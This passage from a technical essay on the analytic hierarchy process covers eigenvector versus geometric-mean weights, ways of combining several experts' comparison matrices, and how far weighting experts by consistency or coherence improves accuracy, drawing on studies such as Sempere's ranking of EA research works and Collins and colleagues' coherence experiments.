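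It is unclear whether real experts judge distant objects more accurately. The newer assumption that they do is based on an earlier experiment by the same researchers, but they also cite a 1957 study by the psychologists Stevens and Galanter in which people erred most about objects in the middle of the range. The students who estimated distances from Milan understated large ratios most, which suggests that comparisons of distant objects are less accurate. The additive formula in the older simulation also gives the largest errors to distant pairs. Until someone measures how real experts' errors vary from pair to pair, any ranking of methods by Δ depends on a guess about those errors.

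### Eigenvector or geometric mean

Most users of the AHP face a simpler choice, between Saaty's eigenvector method and the geometric mean. The choice matters little when the matrix is nearly consistent. *On the similarity between ranking vectors in the pairwise comparison method* (Kułakowski, Mazurek and Strada, 2020) proves that the two methods' estimates of any ratio of weights differ by a factor of at most 1/(1 − K)², where K is Koczkodaj's index, the inconsistency of the worst triad. At the customary threshold of K = 1/3, the factor is 2.25. In the paper's simulation of 901,000 matrices, the differences were much smaller than this bound allows. The four-object matrix with one mistake has an index of 0.75, so the bound is a factor of 16, but the two methods differ by less than 8% on every ratio.

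When they do differ, the mathematical arguments favour the geometric mean. Bozóki and Csató (2026), in *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*, collect five weaknesses of the eigenvector method, none of which the geometric mean shares. One concerns groups of experts, where the favourite object can change with the order in which the analyst combines matrices and derives weights. The other four can affect a single expert:

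- **Direction of the question.** An analyst could ask how many times less important one object is than another, and turn the resulting weights upside down at the end. In a matrix of five objects with a CR of 0.08, the second object comes first under the usual question (0.39 against 0.37) and the first object comes first under the reversed one (0.41 against 0.36).
- **Strength of the answers.** Raising every answer to the same power can change the order of the objects. In a chess tournament with six players, one player beat the winner and lost every other game. If a win counts as less than about 3.5, this player comes last. If it counts as more, the player overtakes three others who won twice.
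- **Response to a change.** Raising an answer in an object's favour can lower its weight or its rank. Csató and Petróczy found no case of this among all the possible matrices for four objects on Saaty's scale, and none with a CR below 0.2 in their random samples of larger matrices.
- **Fit to the answers.** Other weights may fit every answer at least as well and some answers better. In a matrix with a CR of 0.07, the expert says that the first object is 2, 4 and 7 times the others, and the eigenvector weights make it 1.96, 3.63 and 6.52 times. Raising the first weight by about 2% changes these to 2, 3.71 and 6.66 and leaves every other ratio alone.

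Decision theorists call weights "Pareto efficient" if no other weights improve on them in the way the last example describes. This is unrelated to efficiency as Δ(δ), because Pareto efficiency measures how well the weights fit the expert's answers, which may be wrong. In simulations with random matrices, the eigenvector weights were not Pareto efficient in about 10% of cases with four to six objects and in fewer than 1% with 17 or more.

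Bozóki and Csató say it is largely unknown whether these problems are common in practice or arise only in badly inconsistent matrices. The first weakness can appear at almost any level of inconsistency. One of their examples has a CR of 0.0007, but the two objects that change places have weights of 0.15042 and 0.15037, which are too close for any sensible user to rely on their order. In 18 million simulated matrices, the geometric mean gave a good compromise between the weights from the two forms of the question.

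None of the five weaknesses involves true weights, so they show that the eigenvector method can treat an expert's answers oddly, not that its results are less accurate. The argument about accuracy rests on least squares and holds when errors are independent and equally large. For other errors, neither method has a guarantee, and a few wild answers can distort the results of both.

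## Combining the comparisons of several experts

When several experts compare the same objects, the analyst has to turn several matrices into one set of weights. The analyst can average the experts' answers entry by entry and derive weights from the averaged matrix, or derive weights from each expert's matrix and average those. *Transforming AHP Group Decisions into Fuzzy Priorities* gives the usual advice, from Ernest Forman and Kirti Peniwati, to average the answers if the group works as a unit and the weights if its members hold separate positions. With the geometric-mean method, both approaches give the same weights.

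### Two routes to one set of weights

Forman and Peniwati (1996) argue in *Aggregating individual judgments and priorities with the analytic hierarchy process* that a geometric average is needed both for combining experts' judgments and for combining the priorities derived from them. Suppose one expert says that A is twice B and another says that B is twice A. The arithmetic mean of 2 and 1/2 is 1.25 whether A is compared with B or B with A, so the group would rate each object above the other. The geometric mean is 1, so the group would rate them equal.

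Many analysts still average weights arithmetically because the result sums to 1. Mohammadi, Tamburri and Rezaei (2023), in *Unveiling and unraveling aggregation and dispersion fallacies in group MCDM*, object that only the ratios between weights carry information. Suppose one expert gives A, B and C weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With arithmetic averaging, A's weight is 1.6 times B's. If the first expert then rates C nine times higher relative to A and B, that expert's weights become 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90, and A's average weight is only 1.14 times B's, although neither expert has changed their comparison of A with B. With the geometric mean, A's weight is twice B's in both cases.

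For the geometric-mean method, a short calculation shows that the routes agree. Let a_ij^(s) be the answer of expert s, with m experts and n objects. The log weight of object i, before rescaling, is

- (1/n) Σ_j [(1/m) Σ_s ln a_ij^(s)] if the analyst averages the answers first
- (1/m) Σ_s [(1/n) Σ_j ln a_ij^(s)] if the analyst derives the weights first

Both expressions add up the same mn logarithms and divide by mn.

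The eigenvector method can reverse a ranking on which all the experts agree. Bozóki and Csató give an example in which two experts compare five objects and call most pairs equal. Each expert's eigenvector weights put the first object ahead of the second, by 0.231 to 0.224, but the weights from the averaged matrix put the second ahead, by 0.231 to 0.227. The eigenvector method gives an object more weight for beating a strong rival. In each expert's matrix the first object beats the one in third place, but the experts disagree about which object that is, so averaging their matrices removes the advantage. The geometric-mean method ties the first two objects in all three matrices. According to Bozóki and Csató, nobody has yet studied how often the eigenvector method changes the winner in this way.

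### Contradictions that cancel

Averaging can also remove contradictions. In the table below, the true weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 4:2:1, and the first expert is the erratic one from the earlier example.

| | A:B | B:C | A:C | CR | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 |
| Second expert | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.43 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 |
| Geometric mean | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 |

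The first expert's indirect estimate of A against C is 16, eight times the direct answer of 2. The second expert's indirect estimate is 1, an eighth of the direct answer of 8. These inconsistencies cancel when the answers are combined, so the group matrix is perfectly consistent even though both experts fail the 0.10 rule by a wide margin.

On a logarithmic scale, the group's contradiction in any triad is the average of the members' contradictions in that triad, and most of the published bounds follow from this. Escobar, Aguarón and Moreno-Jiménez (2004), in *A note on analytic hierarchy process group consistency*, prove that the group's geometric consistency index cannot exceed that of its most inconsistent member. Brunelli and Fedrizzi (2018), in *Boundary properties of the inconsistency of pairwise comparisons in group decisions*, prove that it cannot exceed even the average of the members'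 values, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. They prove the same limit for Saaty's CI and for the index by Peláez and Lamata. A group therefore passes the 0.10 rule if every member does.

With Koczkodaj's index, a group can score as more inconsistent than its members' average, but not more than its most inconsistent member. Brunelli and Fedrizzi combine a perfectly consistent expert with one whose index is almost 1, and the group's index is 0.96, far above the average of about 0.5. Four of the nine indices they examine have no upper limit on the group's index, so by those measures a group can score as more inconsistent than any of its members.

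Under all nine indices, a group matrix can be less inconsistent than any of its members' matrices. Averaging any inconsistent matrix with a copy in which every answer is inverted gives a table of 1s, which is consistent. Combining answers can therefore lower the measured inconsistency without making any expert more competent. Brunelli and Fedrizzi conclude that nobody should use the inconsistency of a group matrix as a measure of its members' inconsistency.

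Passing the consistency test is not evidence of sound judgment in a large group, because averaging lets even random answers pass. *An experiment on the consistency of aggregated comparison matrices in AHP* (2006) reports simulations in which the averaged matrix always passed once the group was large enough, however inconsistent its members were, and concludes that consistency is a non-issue for such groups. But answers drawn at random from Saaty's scale have a log variance of about 2.6, and averaging over m people divides this by m. A CR of 0.10 corresponds to a residual variance of about 0.36, so a group of eight people who answer at random would meet the 0.10 limit on average. Twenty such people would have a group CR of about 0.04, and their combined weights would be meaningless.

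### Agreement and consistency

The group's CR also does not measure how much the members agree with one another. The next table shows four pairs of experts, again with true weights of 4:2:1.

| | Answers (A:B, B:C, A:C) | Members' CRs | Group CR | Group weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite contradictions | 4, 4, 2 and 1, 1, 8 | 0.43, 0.43 | 0 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 |
| Shared contradiction | 4, 4, 2 and 4, 4, 2 | 0.43, 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 |
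| Opposite rankings | 2, 2, 4 and 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Shared compression | 1.41, 1.41, 2, twice | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.45, 0.32, 0.23 |

A consistency test on the group matrix does not measure whether the experts agree. The matrix can pass when perfectly consistent experts rank the options in opposite orders, and it can fail when experts give identical answers that contain a contradiction. To detect both problems, an analyst has to measure contradiction within each expert's matrix and disagreement between the matrices.

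Two experts' answers can differ in their cycles or in their shifts, but only the shifts affect geometric-mean weights. The two experts with opposite contradictions give answers that differ by a factor of four on every question, yet their weights are identical. A compatibility measure that compares matrices entry by entry would rate them as far apart, while one that compares weights would find no disagreement.

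The best way to combine experts' comparisons depends on why they disagree as well as how much. Mohammadi and colleagues list three causes: uncertainty, when members lack information; conflict, when they have different values; and misunderstanding, when they see the problem from different angles. Averaging works well for uncertainty, but misunderstandings are better cleared up in discussion. When members have different values, the average is a compromise, and there may be no true set of weights for it to approach. *Distance-based aggregation in group AHP* (Szádoczki and Duleba, 2022) compares aggregation methods by how closely the group's ranking matches the members' rankings. This criterion suits a compromise but is weak evidence of accuracy.

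### Errors that experts share

When there is a true answer, agreement is evidence for it only so far as the experts could have gone wrong separately. In the earlier model of private ideas (variance τ²) and random slips (variance σ²), the variance of a log ratio of two weights was 2τ² + 2σ²/n for one expert. If the experts' private ideas are independent, averaging m experts reduces it to

(2τ² + 2σ²/n)/m

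Now suppose that part of each private error, with variance τ_c², is common to all the experts, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook. The common part does not shrink, and the variance is

2τ_c² + (2(τ² − τ_c²) + 2σ²/n)/m

With seven objects, ten experts and both standard deviations equal to 0.3, independent experts would give a standard error of a factor of 1.15. If half of the private variance is common to all ten, the true standard error is a factor of 1.38. An analyst who estimates it from the differences between the experts will report 1.11, because the error they share cancels out of those differences. If the experts shared more of their error, they would agree more closely and the estimated standard error would be even smaller, but the weights would be less accurate.

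This arithmetic would explain why Bernasconi found distortions more harmful than random errors in group results, since averaging removes random errors but leaves any distortion that most people share.

Procedures can also create agreement artificially. *My part is bigger than yours* (2024) mentions a method that progressively modifies the experts' matrices to reduce an index of consensus. The modified matrices agree, but they are no longer separate pieces of evidence. Discussion also makes the experts' answers less independent, though unlike a mechanical adjustment it can bring in new information. By recording everyone's answers before the discussion starts, an analyst can keep the independent answers and still gain that information.

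### Six researchers and fifteen research works

Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, ran into these problems with experts on a question with no known correct answers. In his exercise, whose answers Moss reanalysed, six researchers from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct money and work to wherever they do the most good, judged the relative value of fifteen works. Each researcher spent an hour or two with an app that showed two works at a time and asked how many times more valuable one was than the other. The app sorted the works in a way that made circular preferences impossible, so the answers could contradict each other only about how much more valuable one work was than another.

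Individual experts' comparisons contained large inconsistencies. One researcher, Misha Yagudin, judged one work to be twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. These answers imply that the first work is 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but when he compared the two directly, his answer was 33. Another researcher, Gavin Leech, paid particular attention to being consistent, and Sempere calls his answers generally consistent, but one pair of works differed by a factor of 10 when Sempere calculated it one way and 50,000 another way.

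The researchers mostly ranked the works in a similar order, but their scales were very different. The most and least valuable works were 5.1 orders of magnitude apart for Fin Moorhouse (a factor of about 126,000) and 12.6 for Leech (about four trillion), with an average of 7.6 across the six. As with the cautious expert, an inconsistency index cannot show which scale is right. If all six had ranked the works identically, the geometric mean would have spanned the average of their ranges, a compromise between scales.

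Sempere had planned to treat the combined estimate as a good guess at the truth and build forecasts on it, but the results made him doubt this. He thought each researcher might know something and report it noisily, in which case averaging helps, or the exercise might be a case of "garbage in, garbage out". He worried most about the difference in ranges. He also noticed that some participants were unsure what "value" meant, for instance whether to subtract what would have happened anyway. If they answered different questions, part of their disagreement was not error, and averaging it away doesn't bring the estimate closer to the truth. Linch Zhang may also have shown slight personal bias, since he rated one of his own posts higher than the others did, though his rating of another was at the low end.

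For the next round, Sempere suggests that participants make their own estimates, revise them to be more self-consistent, and then talk to one another before he combines the results. This order keeps the experts' estimates independent of each other until they talk, but revising for consistency makes each expert's own answers depend on one another.

### Measuring consistency and agreement separately

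Moss replaced Sempere's method of combining answers with the regression described earlier. Sempere took the geometric mean of the ratios implied by the chains leading from a work to a reference work. In his illustration, chains of three, two and one answers imply ratios of 60, 20 and 25, whose geometric mean is 31. This method gives the longest chain as much influence as the direct answer, although the longest chain accumulates errors from three answers. If the answers have independent errors of equal variance, least squares weights the chains by 1/3, 1/2 and 1 and gives about 28.

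The regression estimates each researcher's inconsistency, σ, from that researcher's answers alone. Moss measures agreement separately with Lin's concordance coefficient, which compares two researchers' estimated log values and is 1 only if the values are identical. The last column shows each researcher's average agreement with the other five.

| Researcher | Inconsistency (σ) | Average agreement with the others |
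|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Moorhouse | 1.04 | 0.51 |
| Leech | 2.22 | 0.68 |
| Sevilla | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Yagudin | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Gooen | 0.93 | 0.71 |

Leech was by far the least consistent, but he and Yagudin agreed more closely (0.91) than any other pair. Moorhouse agreed least with the others, despite being nearly as consistent as the rest. Yagudin's discrepancy of 400 against 33 is fairly ordinary. With a σ of 0.87, a chain of three answers would typically differ from a direct answer by a factor of about six, and his differed by a factor of twelve.

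The coefficient for all six researchers together was 0.70, a level of agreement that impressed Moss. Sempere saw wide disagreement in the same answers. Both reactions are reasonable, because the works differ so much in value that researchers can disagree about particular ratios by a factor of a hundred and still get a high coefficient if they only agree on which works are important and which are trivial. The coefficient also depends on the reference work, whose value Moss fixes at 1 for every researcher. A researcher who thinks unusually highly of that work will appear to undervalue the other fourteen.

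Moss combines the researchers' comparisons by fitting his two-layer model of private valuations and noisy reports, known as a mixed model. The 95% interval for Shannon's paper runs from 44 to 10,740 times the value of the reference work. This is narrower than the interval from Leech's answers alone, but still spans a factor of more than 200. Moss suspects that the model gets the level of uncertainty wrong, because some works are harder to judge than others and because researchers may have had different concepts of value in mind. The model also uses the same σ for every researcher, which is doubtful given the table. It also cannot detect a belief that all six share, which is a real possibility because one colleague picked them from one small movement.

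### Pooling incomplete matrices

Sempere's researchers did not compare all 105 pairs of works, and experts often skip pairs they feel unable to judge. *Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values* handles missing comparisons by treating each answer from each expert as a separate observation in a single regression. Experts can skip different pairs, as long as a chain of answers, from anyone, links each object to one whose weight the analyst already knows. (An analyst who knows no weights can fix one object's value at 1, as Moss does.) For example, if one expert compares only A with B and another compares only B with C, their combined answers can provide weights for all three objects, though neither expert's answers could alone.

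Averaging the experts' weights and pooling their answers are no longer equivalent when experts skip pairs. Suppose one expert answers 2, 2 and 4 for A against B, B against C and A against C, while another answers 8 and 1 for the first two pairs and skips the last. Deriving each expert's weights and averaging them makes A four times B. Pooling the five answers makes A 3.67 times B, which is closer to the first expert's view because that expert gave more answers. Whether this is desirable depends on why the second expert skipped a pair, since admitting not to know one comparison does not make an expert less reliable on the others.

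Pooling also mixes inconsistency within each expert's answers with disagreement between experts. For the two perfectly consistent experts with opposite rankings, the pooled regression has a residual standard deviation of 1.2, as if a typical answer were off by a factor of 3.3. This correctly indicates that the group disagrees, but neither expert has any inconsistent answers to correct.

More answers narrow the confidence intervals, but the pooled method makes them too narrow. It assumes that all errors are independent, although an expert's answers about the same object all depend on that expert's private idea of its value. In the example with seven objects, ten experts and both standard deviations at 0.3, the pooled regression gives a standard error of a factor of 1.09 instead of the correct 1.15, even if the experts' private ideas are independent of one another. On the logarithmic scale,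 its intervals are about 40% too narrow. Moss's mixed model avoids this by including a separate term for each expert's private values.

The paper recognises a different weakness, its assumption that all experts' answers have the same variance. It recommends that every expert give some surplus answers, so that the analyst can estimate each expert's variance and give more weight to the more precise experts.

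## Giving more consistent experts more weight

Weighting all experts equally wastes information if some are more careful than others. An analyst can use consistency to set each expert's weight, not only to accept or reject the expert's matrix. The statistical argument for weighting by consistency is simple and correct, but it assumes that experts differ only in the size of their random errors.

### Inverse-variance weights

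To keep the experts' weights apart from the objects' priority weights, call them shares. The analyst takes a weighted geometric mean of the experts' priority weights, in which expert s has the share v_s and the shares sum to 1. With n objects and independent log errors of variance σ_s², one expert's log ratio of two weights has the variance 2σ_s²/n. For the panel, the variance is

(2/n) Σ v_s² σ_s²

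Moving a small part of one expert's share to another changes this sum in proportion to the difference between their values of v_s σ_s². At the minimum, no such move can reduce the sum, so v_s σ_s² must be the same for every expert. Each share is therefore proportional to 1/σ_s².

Suppose that two experts compare seven objects. The careful expert has a σ of 0.3, so a typical answer is off by a factor of 1.35, and the rough expert has a σ of 0.6, a factor of 1.8. Weighting the experts in proportion to 1/σ², which is 11.1 for the careful expert and 2.8 for the rough one, gives them shares of 80% and 20%. If A's weight is three times B's according to the careful expert and six times B's according to the rough one, the plain geometric mean of the two ratios is 4.2 and the weighted one is 3.4.

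| | One standard error of a ratio of weights |
|---|---|
| Careful expert alone | 1.17 |
| Rough expert alone | 1.38 |
| Equal shares | 1.20 |
| Shares of 80% and 20% | 1.15 |

A plain average of two experts' judgments is less accurate than the more consistent expert's judgments alone whenever one expert's variance is more than three times the other's.

### Few answers behind each share

The analyst does not know σ² and must estimate it with the residual variance s², which is based only on the surplus answers. The next table shows the effect of this for two experts whose log errors are independent and normal. Its last two columns compare the variance of the combined estimate with its variance when both experts get equal weight.

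| Objects | Surplus answers per expert | Chance that an expert with half the other's σ gets the smaller share | Change in variance, equally precise experts | Change in variance, one expert with half the other's σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 30% | +50% | +16% |
| 4 | 3 | 14% | +25% | −17% |
| 5 | 6 | 6% | +14% | −27% |
| 7 | 15 | 0.5% | +6% | −33% |

If two experts are equally precise and each gives k surplus answers, weights estimated from s² raise the variance by a fraction of exactly 1/(k + 1) compared with equal weights, because chance differences in s² push the weights away from one half. With three objects, the analyst does better to weight the experts equally even when one's standard deviation is half the other's. With seven objects and the same difference in precision, the estimated weights capture most of the possible 36% reduction in variance.

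Inverse-variance weighting assumes well-behaved errors, and a few extreme answers can distort the weights. It would give Leech, the least consistent of the six researchers whose answers Moss analysed, 3% of the total weight. If the analyst first removed the four answers that Moss removed, Leech's share would be 18%.

### The expert who calls everything equal

An expert who answers 1 to every question has a residual variance s² of zero, so the weight 1/s² is infinite and this expert alone determines the combined result. All objects then come out equal, whatever the other experts answered.

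Setting a floor under s² helps less than one might expect. Suppose nine experts each have an s² of 0.09 and rate A at four times C, while a tenth rates everything equal and so has an s² of zero. With a floor of 0.01, the tenth expert gets as much weight as the other nine together, and the combined rating puts A at only twice C. With equal weights, A would be about 3.5 times C.

Milder versions of this expert are harder to spot. If two experts have identical knowledge but one reports the square root of every ratio, that expert's logarithms, including the errors, are half as large. The residual variance is then a quarter of the other expert's, so inverse-variance weighting gives the expert who reports square roots four times the weight. If the two answer 9 and 3 about the same pair, equal weights give 5.2 and inverse-variance weights give 3.7. Weighting by consistency therefore pulls a panel's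 result toward the members who report the least extreme ratios.

Even when all experts use the same scale, the residual variance leaves out τ², the variance of the errors in an expert's beliefs about the objects. The best shares are therefore proportional to 1/(τ² + σ²/n). If the careful and the rough expert both have a τ of 0.3, these shares are 58% and 42%, and using 80% and 20% would give a variance 17% higher than equal shares would. So weighting by consistency can do harm even if the analyst knows both values of σ exactly and the careful expert's beliefs are as good as the rough expert's.

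Whether weighting helps in practice depends on how slips and false beliefs are correlated in real people, which only experiments can show. Kadenko and Tsyganok's modified method, which gives more influence to the spanning trees that fit best, did no better than the plain average on real answers about coloured figures. Most of the other evidence comes from a neighbouring field.

### Coherence in probability judgements

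People who judge the probabilities of related events also contradict themselves. Psychologists call a set of probabilities coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. For instance, if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens must equal the sum of their probabilities.

Suppose an expert gives A a probability of 0.7, B 0.3 and "A or B" 0.8, where A and B exclude each other. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.2 too high. The usual repair is to find the nearest coherent set, which is 0.63, 0.23 and 0.87. The distance between the two sets, here 0.12, measures the expert's incoherence. This is the same operation as replacing a comparison matrix with the nearest consistent one. In *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2008) proposed an early way of combining forecasters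 who contradict themselves or skip questions. Later researchers used incoherence to decide how much weight to give each forecaster.

*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) reports accuracy gains of up to 30% over a plain average. The participants were 58 psychology undergraduates, who judged four statements on each of 60 topics. For example, they gave probabilities that the first man on the moon was Neil Armstrong, that it was not Armstrong, that it was Buzz Aldrin, and that it was one of the two. The method adjusted each student's probabilities to make them coherent and also gave more coherent students more weight, so part of the gain probably comes from the adjustment.

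Karvetski and colleagues also had to deal with the many people who say 0.5 when they have no idea, which is the equivalent in probability judgments of calling everything equal. Giving 0.5 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation is perfectly coherent. But giving 0.5 to Armstrong, 0.5 to Aldrin and 0.5 to "one of the two" breaks the addition rule, with an incoherence of 0.29. The version of their weighting that worked best used the addition rule and left out the negation rule.

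*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) tested a method closer to pairwise comparison. People judged probabilities either directly or by the ratio method, which derives probabilities from relative judgements. The questions included forecasts and events with known distributions. Adjusting the probabilities to make them coherent always improved accuracy, and more coherent people tended to be more accurate. Weighting people by coherence could improve accuracy further, but the gain depended on the form of the question and the weighting method. Weighting also helped more on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones. People were about equally overconfident under both methods, so asking for ratios did not correct this systematic error.

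### Six experiments on general knowledge and turtles

*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023), the most detailed study, reanalyzes Karvetski's two experiments and four others, with 2,858 participants, that Wu and colleagues published in 2017. The study made everyone's probabilities coherent first, so any further gain had to come from the weighting.

They compared three functions that turn a person's incoherence, ι, into a weight. Each has a parameter β that the analyst chooses. At β = 0 everyone gets equal weight, and as β grows the most coherent people get more and more of the weight. The table gives the weights of three people whose incoherence is 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

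| Function | Formula | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−βι) | 1, 0.90, 0.74 | 1, 0.37, 0.05 |
| Linear difference | ((ι_max − ι)/ι_max)^β | 1, 0.67, 0 | 1, 0.02, 0 |
| Rank | (1/rank)^β | 1, 0.50, 0.33 | 1, 0.001, 0.00002 |

Unlike 1/s², none of these functions can exceed 1, so one perfectly coherent person cannot dominate the panel's result unless β is large. Collins and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of each size from 1 to 100 people and combined each group's judgements with every function at β values of 1, 10 and 100. They measured accuracy by the mean absolute error.

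On the general-knowledge questions, weighting reduced the error by up to 21.4% compared with equal weights. It helped more when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire. Even in groups of two people, weighting beat equal weights in more than 82% of the draws when the statements were spaced out, and in at least 59% when the statements about a topic came one after another. All the groups came from the same 30 students in one experiment and the same 28 in the other, so the thousands of draws don't show how much the result would vary with new students.

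The measure also overstates the method's benefit. Someone who thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true has an expected absolute error of 0.42 if they say 70%, but only 0.30 if they claim to be certain. High values of β give more weight to people who are both coherent and certain, which lowers the absolute error even if they know no more than others. Karvetski and colleagues scored the same answers by squared error, which does not reward false certainty, and still found gains, so the effect is probably real but smaller than 21.4%.

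The four later experiments used an imaginary island with two similar-looking species of turtle that differ in how often they carry certain genes. Half of the participants learned how common each species was and how often each species carried each form of a gene. They had to work out how common the forms were overall and how likely a turtle with a given form was to belong to one species. The other half received those answers and worked backwards. Bayes' theorem gives every missing number exactly. In these experiments, weighting participants by consistency reduced the error by up to 38.0%. The largest reduction came with the linear-difference function, a β of 10 and groups of 100.

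### Why coherence weighting can work

Collins and colleagues offer two explanations, and the two sets of experiments distinguish between them fairly well. In the turtle task, coherence is part of accuracy, because applying Bayes' theorem correctly to the given numbers makes a person's answers both coherent and accurate.

Coherence can be a sign of knowledge, though it does not produce the right answer. In the moon landing example, somebody who knows that Armstrong was first will without effort give him a probability of 1, Aldrin 0 and "one of the two" 1, even if the questions are an hour apart. Somebody who is guessing has to remember earlier guesses to stay coherent. This is why spacing the questions helped. When related questions are asked together, people who know the addition rule can make their guesses add up, so their coherence shows knowledge of the rule rather than of the moon landings.

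How an analyst should ask questions depends on why consistency is linked to accuracy. If consistency is part of being right, the analyst should make it easy to achieve, for example by showing related questions together. If it is instead a sign of knowledge, the analyst should make it hard to achieve, because guessers can also pass an easy test.

### When weighting cost accuracy

Under both explanations, people can be coherent and wrong. On general-knowledge questions, a person who is certain that Aldrin was first on the Moon is as coherent as one who knows the answer. High values of β lowered the average error but beat equal weighting slightly less often, because such a person occasionally dominated the group.

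In the turtle task, four participants answered 0.5 to everything. These answers counted as coherent under the rules but were off by about 0.25 on average. With β at 100, a group's estimate comes almost entirely from its most coherent members. In one condition, groups of 100 were less accurate than groups of 25 because they were more likely to include one of the four. If a pool of 350 people contains one such person, a random group of 25 includes them about 7% of the time, and a group of 100 about 25% of the time. Weighting by coherence was still more accurate than equal weighting in the large groups.

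Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that weighting analysts by coherence did slightly worse than a plain average. They gave 50 British intelligence analysts the base rates of four tribes and twelve clues about a detained man, and asked how likely he was to belong to each tribe. The four probabilities should have summed to 1, but on average they summed to 1.54 in one group and 1.77 in the other, which had used a standard intelligence technique. Rescaling them to sum to 1 cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15, and a plain average of all 50 analysts brought it down to 0.09.

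Mandel and colleagues also ran random numbers through the same procedure. Repair cut the random numbers' error from 0.33 to 0.21, about the same proportion as for the analysts, so a large gain from repair does not show that the analysts knew anything. The analysts beat random numbers, but their answers gave little information about which tribe was likelier. The weighting may have failed because coherence cannot identify the knowledgeable members of a panel that has hardly any.

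### Coherence as a trait of the person

There is little evidence that an analyst can measure people's coherence once and use it to weight their judgements on every topic. Collins and colleagues weighted each student's judgements on one general-knowledge topic by their average incoherence on the other 59. This produced almost no reliable gain when the statements about a topic came together, and a small, erratic gain when they were spaced out. In the turtle task, coherence on one kind of probability helped with the other kind, but much less than coherence on the same judgements. Both kinds require Bayes' theorem, so this result only shows transfer between similar tasks.

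Earlier studies by George Wright, Peter Ayton and others, from 1987 to 1994, found no consistent correlation between coherence and accuracy, and Wright's group concluded in 1994 that individual differences in coherence might not predict accuracy. Collins and colleagues reply that the studies had too few participants to detect a plausible correlation. (Detecting a correlation of 0.2 four times out of five takes nearly 200 people.) They also say that the accuracy score counted errors in both directions, but the coherence score let them cancel, so somebody whose probabilities summed to 1.2 on one topic and 0.8 on the next would look perfectly coherent.

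The reply removes the evidence against a link but provides none for one. More recent studies do provide some. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave five problems that call for Bayes' theorem to undergraduates, ordinary forecasters and "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% of participants in a large tournament of geopolitical forecasts. Depending on the problem, 34% to 78% of the superforecasters solved it, compared with 13% to 49% of the ordinary forecasters and 5% to 44% of the undergraduates. Superforecasters who got a problem wrong were about as far off as the others who got it wrong.

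Comparing an elite group with everyone else makes a link look stronger than it would be within an ordinary panel. The superforecasters also differed in other ways, such as education and working in teams. Across all participants, the correlations between the different measures of good judgement averaged only 0.20.

Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, built a questionnaire that tests how well people understand and apply the rules of probability. In three tournaments with prizes for accuracy, people with higher scores made better forecasts, and the questionnaire predicted accuracy better than any other personal or demographic measure they had collected. In an earlier study of 243 members of a public forecasting site, Ho and Budescu (2020) found that people with higher questionnaire scores tended to have lower error scores.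 The correlation was −0.41, so the questionnaire explained about 17% of the variation in accuracy.

They also used the scores to combine forecasts. Keeping only a highly coherent subset of people was the best method that relied on differences between people, but second best overall. Ho reports the same pattern in two samples in *Developing and Validating a Method of Coherence-Based Judgment Aggregation*. A statistical method that used no information about the forecasters' abilities was the most accurate, although the statistical methods varied more in performance.

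The questionnaire measures whether people know the rules, not whether their forecasts contradict each other. An equivalent for pairwise comparison would test whether an expert understands that if A is twice as large as B, and B is three times as large as C, then A is six times as large as C. Understanding this helps an expert use the scale properly, but it may also help someone who is guessing to guess consistently.

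### Telling the objects apart

An expert can be consistent by giving every case the same answer. To address this, David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed an index that divides the variance between judgements of different cases by the variance between repeated judgements of the same case. To score well, experts need to distinguish between cases and judge each one consistently. The idea goes back to the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, and Mellers and colleagues summarise it as a minimum standard for when nobody knows the truth. A good judge gives similar judgements to similar cases and different judgements to different ones.

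Consistency here means giving the same answer twice, not the consistency of a matrix. In one study that Mellers and colleagues describe, 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure for 45 patients described on paper, five of whom appeared twice. The two estimates for the same patient differed by more than 10 percentage points in 38% of cases. An analyst can check experts' consistency in the same way by repeating a few of the questions used to fill in a comparison matrix.

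A version of the index for matrices would divide the variance of an expert's log weights by the residual variance. An expert who calls everything equal has no variance in the weights, so gets no influence. The index can also correct for scale. Moorhouse looked twice as consistent as Leech, but Moorhouse's values for the fifteen works spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude and Leech's spanned 12.6. Dividing each range by the researcher's σ gives 4.9 for Moorhouse and 5.7 for Leech, so on this rough measure Leech was slightly better at telling the works apart.

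But the index favours exaggeration. If two experts make slips of the same size but one squares every ratio, that expert's log weights have four times the variance and the score is four times as high. The index also doesn't detect false beliefs, because an expert who is sure of the wrong order can score highly by repeating it perfectly and keeping the objects far apart. Weiss and others found a strong correlation between accuracy and a combined measure of this kind in golf putting, but golfers see how well they did after every stroke.

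### Weights from tested accuracy

The alternative is to measure experts' accuracy on questions with known answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for doing this, the classical model. In *Performance-Weighted Aggregation*, Collins, Mandel and Budescu (2023) list three possible bases for weighting judges: past performance, performance on related tasks and coherence.

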